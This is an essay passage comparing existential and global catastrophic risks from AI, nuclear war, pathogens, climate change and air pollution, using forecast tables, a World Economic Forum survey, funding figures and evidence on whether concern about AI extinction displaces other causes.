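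Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury argued in 2020 that writers on the end of the world often treat the end of white, Western societies as the end of humanity, and overlook peoples whose worlds colonisers have already destroyed. Émile Torres, a former longtermist, objects that longtermism can make a disaster that kills enormous numbers of people look minor if humanity as a whole recovers. Torres applies this objection particularly to climate change, because poor countries will suffer most from it.

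Environmental degradation would probably rank near the top if risks were ranked by how many peoples permanently lose their homeland or way of life. Rising seas threaten to make some low-lying island states uninhabitable, and their people could lose their homelands permanently.

*Endgame Philosophy* argues that genocide meets Bostrom's definition of existential risk, since those who commit it want to remake humanity permanently. This stretches the definition too far, because even a successful genocide usually leaves most of humanity's possible futures open.

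Longtermists can answer that calling a risk "existential" puts it in a category and doesn't measure how much each victim matters, and that extinction would destroy every people and culture, including those that have already survived the most. This is a good answer to the charge that preventing extinction serves only a privileged few, but it doesn't settle how to divide money between reducing extinction risk by a tiny amount and helping a community that is losing its home now. Bostrom's 2013 warning against "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy" shows the attitude these critics fear. Ord, who is more moderate, supports some spending on disasters that humanity would survive, because they could make an existential catastrophe more likely.

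### Four yardsticks

A definition of the worst outcome can also leave out the long-term future altogether. Kemp and colleagues use both common thresholds for a global catastrophe, the loss of 10% and of 25% of the population, and add severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They chose 10% because a loss that large has happened before, and 25% to mark a loss without precedent, but they admit that both numbers are partly arbitrary.

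The table compares the hazards on these thresholds, on extinction and on expected deaths. The percentages for AI, nuclear war and pathogens are the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100. The tournament had no question about a 25% loss, but the chance of one must lie between the chance of extinction and the chance of a 10% loss, so the table shows that range.

The expected deaths are rough calculations from the same forecasts. The low end assumes that every catastrophe short of extinction kills 10% of 8.2 billion people, and the high end that it kills nearly everyone. For nuclear war, the low end is:

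**0.074% × 8.2 billion + (4% − 0.074%) × 0.82 billion ≈ 38 million**

The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that higher temperatures from climate change would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100 with 4.1 °C of warming, and 9 million with 2.4 °C. Kemp cites an estimate that particles from burning fossil fuels killed 10.2 million people in 2012. Other estimates are nearer 5 million a year. The table assumes that the yearly toll from this air pollution falls steadily from one of those two figures to zero by 2100. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

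| Hazard | Extinction | Loss of 25% | Loss of 10% | Expected deaths by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 0.38% to 2.13% | 2.13% | 46 to 175 million |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.074% to 4% | 4% | 38 to 328 million |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 0.01% to 0.85% | 0.85% | 8 to 70 million |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.0018% to 1% | 1% | 8 to 82 million |
| Climate change | About 0.001% at most, over all time (Halstead, direct risk) | — | — | 9 to 83 million, from temperature alone |
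| Air pollution from fossil fuels | — | — | — | 185 to 377 million |
| Biodiversity loss | — | — | — | — |

For a loss of 10% of people, nuclear war ranks above AI, and natural pathogens rank slightly above engineered ones. Nuclear war also ranks above AI on expected deaths if the average catastrophe short of extinction kills more than about 14% of people.

There is a good case for ranking environmental degradation first by expected deaths, mostly because air pollution already kills millions of people a year. That toll doesn't depend on a catastrophe that may never happen. But many of the people who die are old, so each death usually takes fewer years of life than a death in a war would. The ranking also depends on whose forecasts are used. The AI experts' median forecasts, 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, imply at least 320 million expected deaths from AI, which is well within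 the range for pollution. All of these totals use medians, and a few very high estimates would raise the averages.

### A ranking that environmental risks lead

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks extreme weather as the most severe risk over the next ten years, followed by biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse, then critical change to the Earth's natural systems. Harm from AI is fifth of 33 risks, while biological, chemical or nuclear weapons are 20th and infectious diseases 22nd. Environmental risks have dominated the ten-year list since 2017, according to the Forum's article on the results, *Global Risks* (2026).

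The Forum surveyed more than 1,300 people from universities, business, government, international organisations and civil society in August and September 2025. It found them through its own network, so they are not a random sample of experts. Respondents rated the likely severity of each risk on a scale from 1 to 7. The Forum defines a global risk as a possible event that would harm a significant proportion of the world's economic output, population or natural resources.

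None of the survey's questions are about extinction. A respondent could reasonably give 7, the highest score, to a decade of ruinous floods and droughts, leaving no higher score for the death of everyone. It is also unclear how much respondents should lower a terrible event's score if it is unlikely. Ord could agree with the respondents about the next ten years without changing his estimates for the next hundred. When the Forum refers to "the existential nature of environmental risks", it seems to mean that they are fundamental and long-lasting. The survey is evidence that well-connected people expect severe environmental damage, an expectation few existential-risk researchers would dispute.

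### The largest risk and the best use of money

Someone deciding where to give money needs to know how much an extra dollar would reduce each risk, as well as how large the risk is. Suppose that $1 billion would cut a 10% risk by a thousandth of its size and a 0.1% risk by a fifth. The first would fall by 0.01 percentage points and the second by 0.02, so the money would be better spent on the smaller risk.

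Neglect mostly strengthens the case for working on AI and pathogens. In the original version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2021) count $196 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had made by December 2021 for potential risks from AI, not all of them existential, and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Halstead's figure for a single year's climate spending is roughly 5,000 times those AI grants combined. The gap is enormous, even though this comparison exaggerates it, because much of the climate money pays for power stations and vehicles that people would need anyway, and Open Philanthropy is only one funder.

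It is harder to say which risk is easiest to reduce. Engineers know how to replace a coal plant, but nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI more capable than people will share human goals. Trying to reduce a risk can also increase it. Cremer and Kemp consider building advanced AI especially risky, and they complain that *The Precipice* recommends research on making it safe instead of delaying or stopping its development. Safety research could encourage companies to build AI faster if it makes the technology more useful.

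Side benefits favour cutting emissions. Kemp points out that burning less fossil fuel would also clean the air and reduce conflict over oil. He cites an estimate that coal power in the United States does health damage worth 0.8 to 5.6 times what it adds to the economy. A government that thought climate change had no chance of causing extinction would still have good reasons to close coal plants. Slowing down AI might also have side benefits, such as less surveillance and disinformation, but it would delay any benefits of the technology.

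### Has AI risk displaced other causes?

Richards and his colleagues also argued that people have limited attention, so making extinction from AI a global priority would probably distract them from problems such as climate change and pandemics. That is possible, but a new worry can also draw attention to related problems or take it away from something unimportant.

The best direct evidence compares different worries about AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments in 2025 with a total of 10,800 participants. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes from AI, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. However, an online experiment can't show how news coverage or budgets change over several years.

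Present-day harms from AI still drew attention and money in 2023, when extinction from AI became front-page news, which is also fairly reassuring. In August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against those harms. The grant was more than twice the foundation's largest earlier grant to the group. In October, President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. We can't tell from these examples how much attention or money those causes would have received without the publicity about extinction.

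There is less evidence about environmental causes. Environmental risks fell in the World Economic Forum's latest two-year ranking, but probably not because of fear of AI, since harm from AI was only 30th on that list. Economic risks and conflict between countries over trade and finance rose the most. In the ten-year ranking, AI rose one place to fifth, while the three leading environmental risks stayed on top.

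Competition is more likely inside a single charitable fund, where a grant for AI safety uses money that could have gone to another cause. Even there, the grant may not take money from environmental work, because a donor who gives less to AI might fund malaria nets instead.
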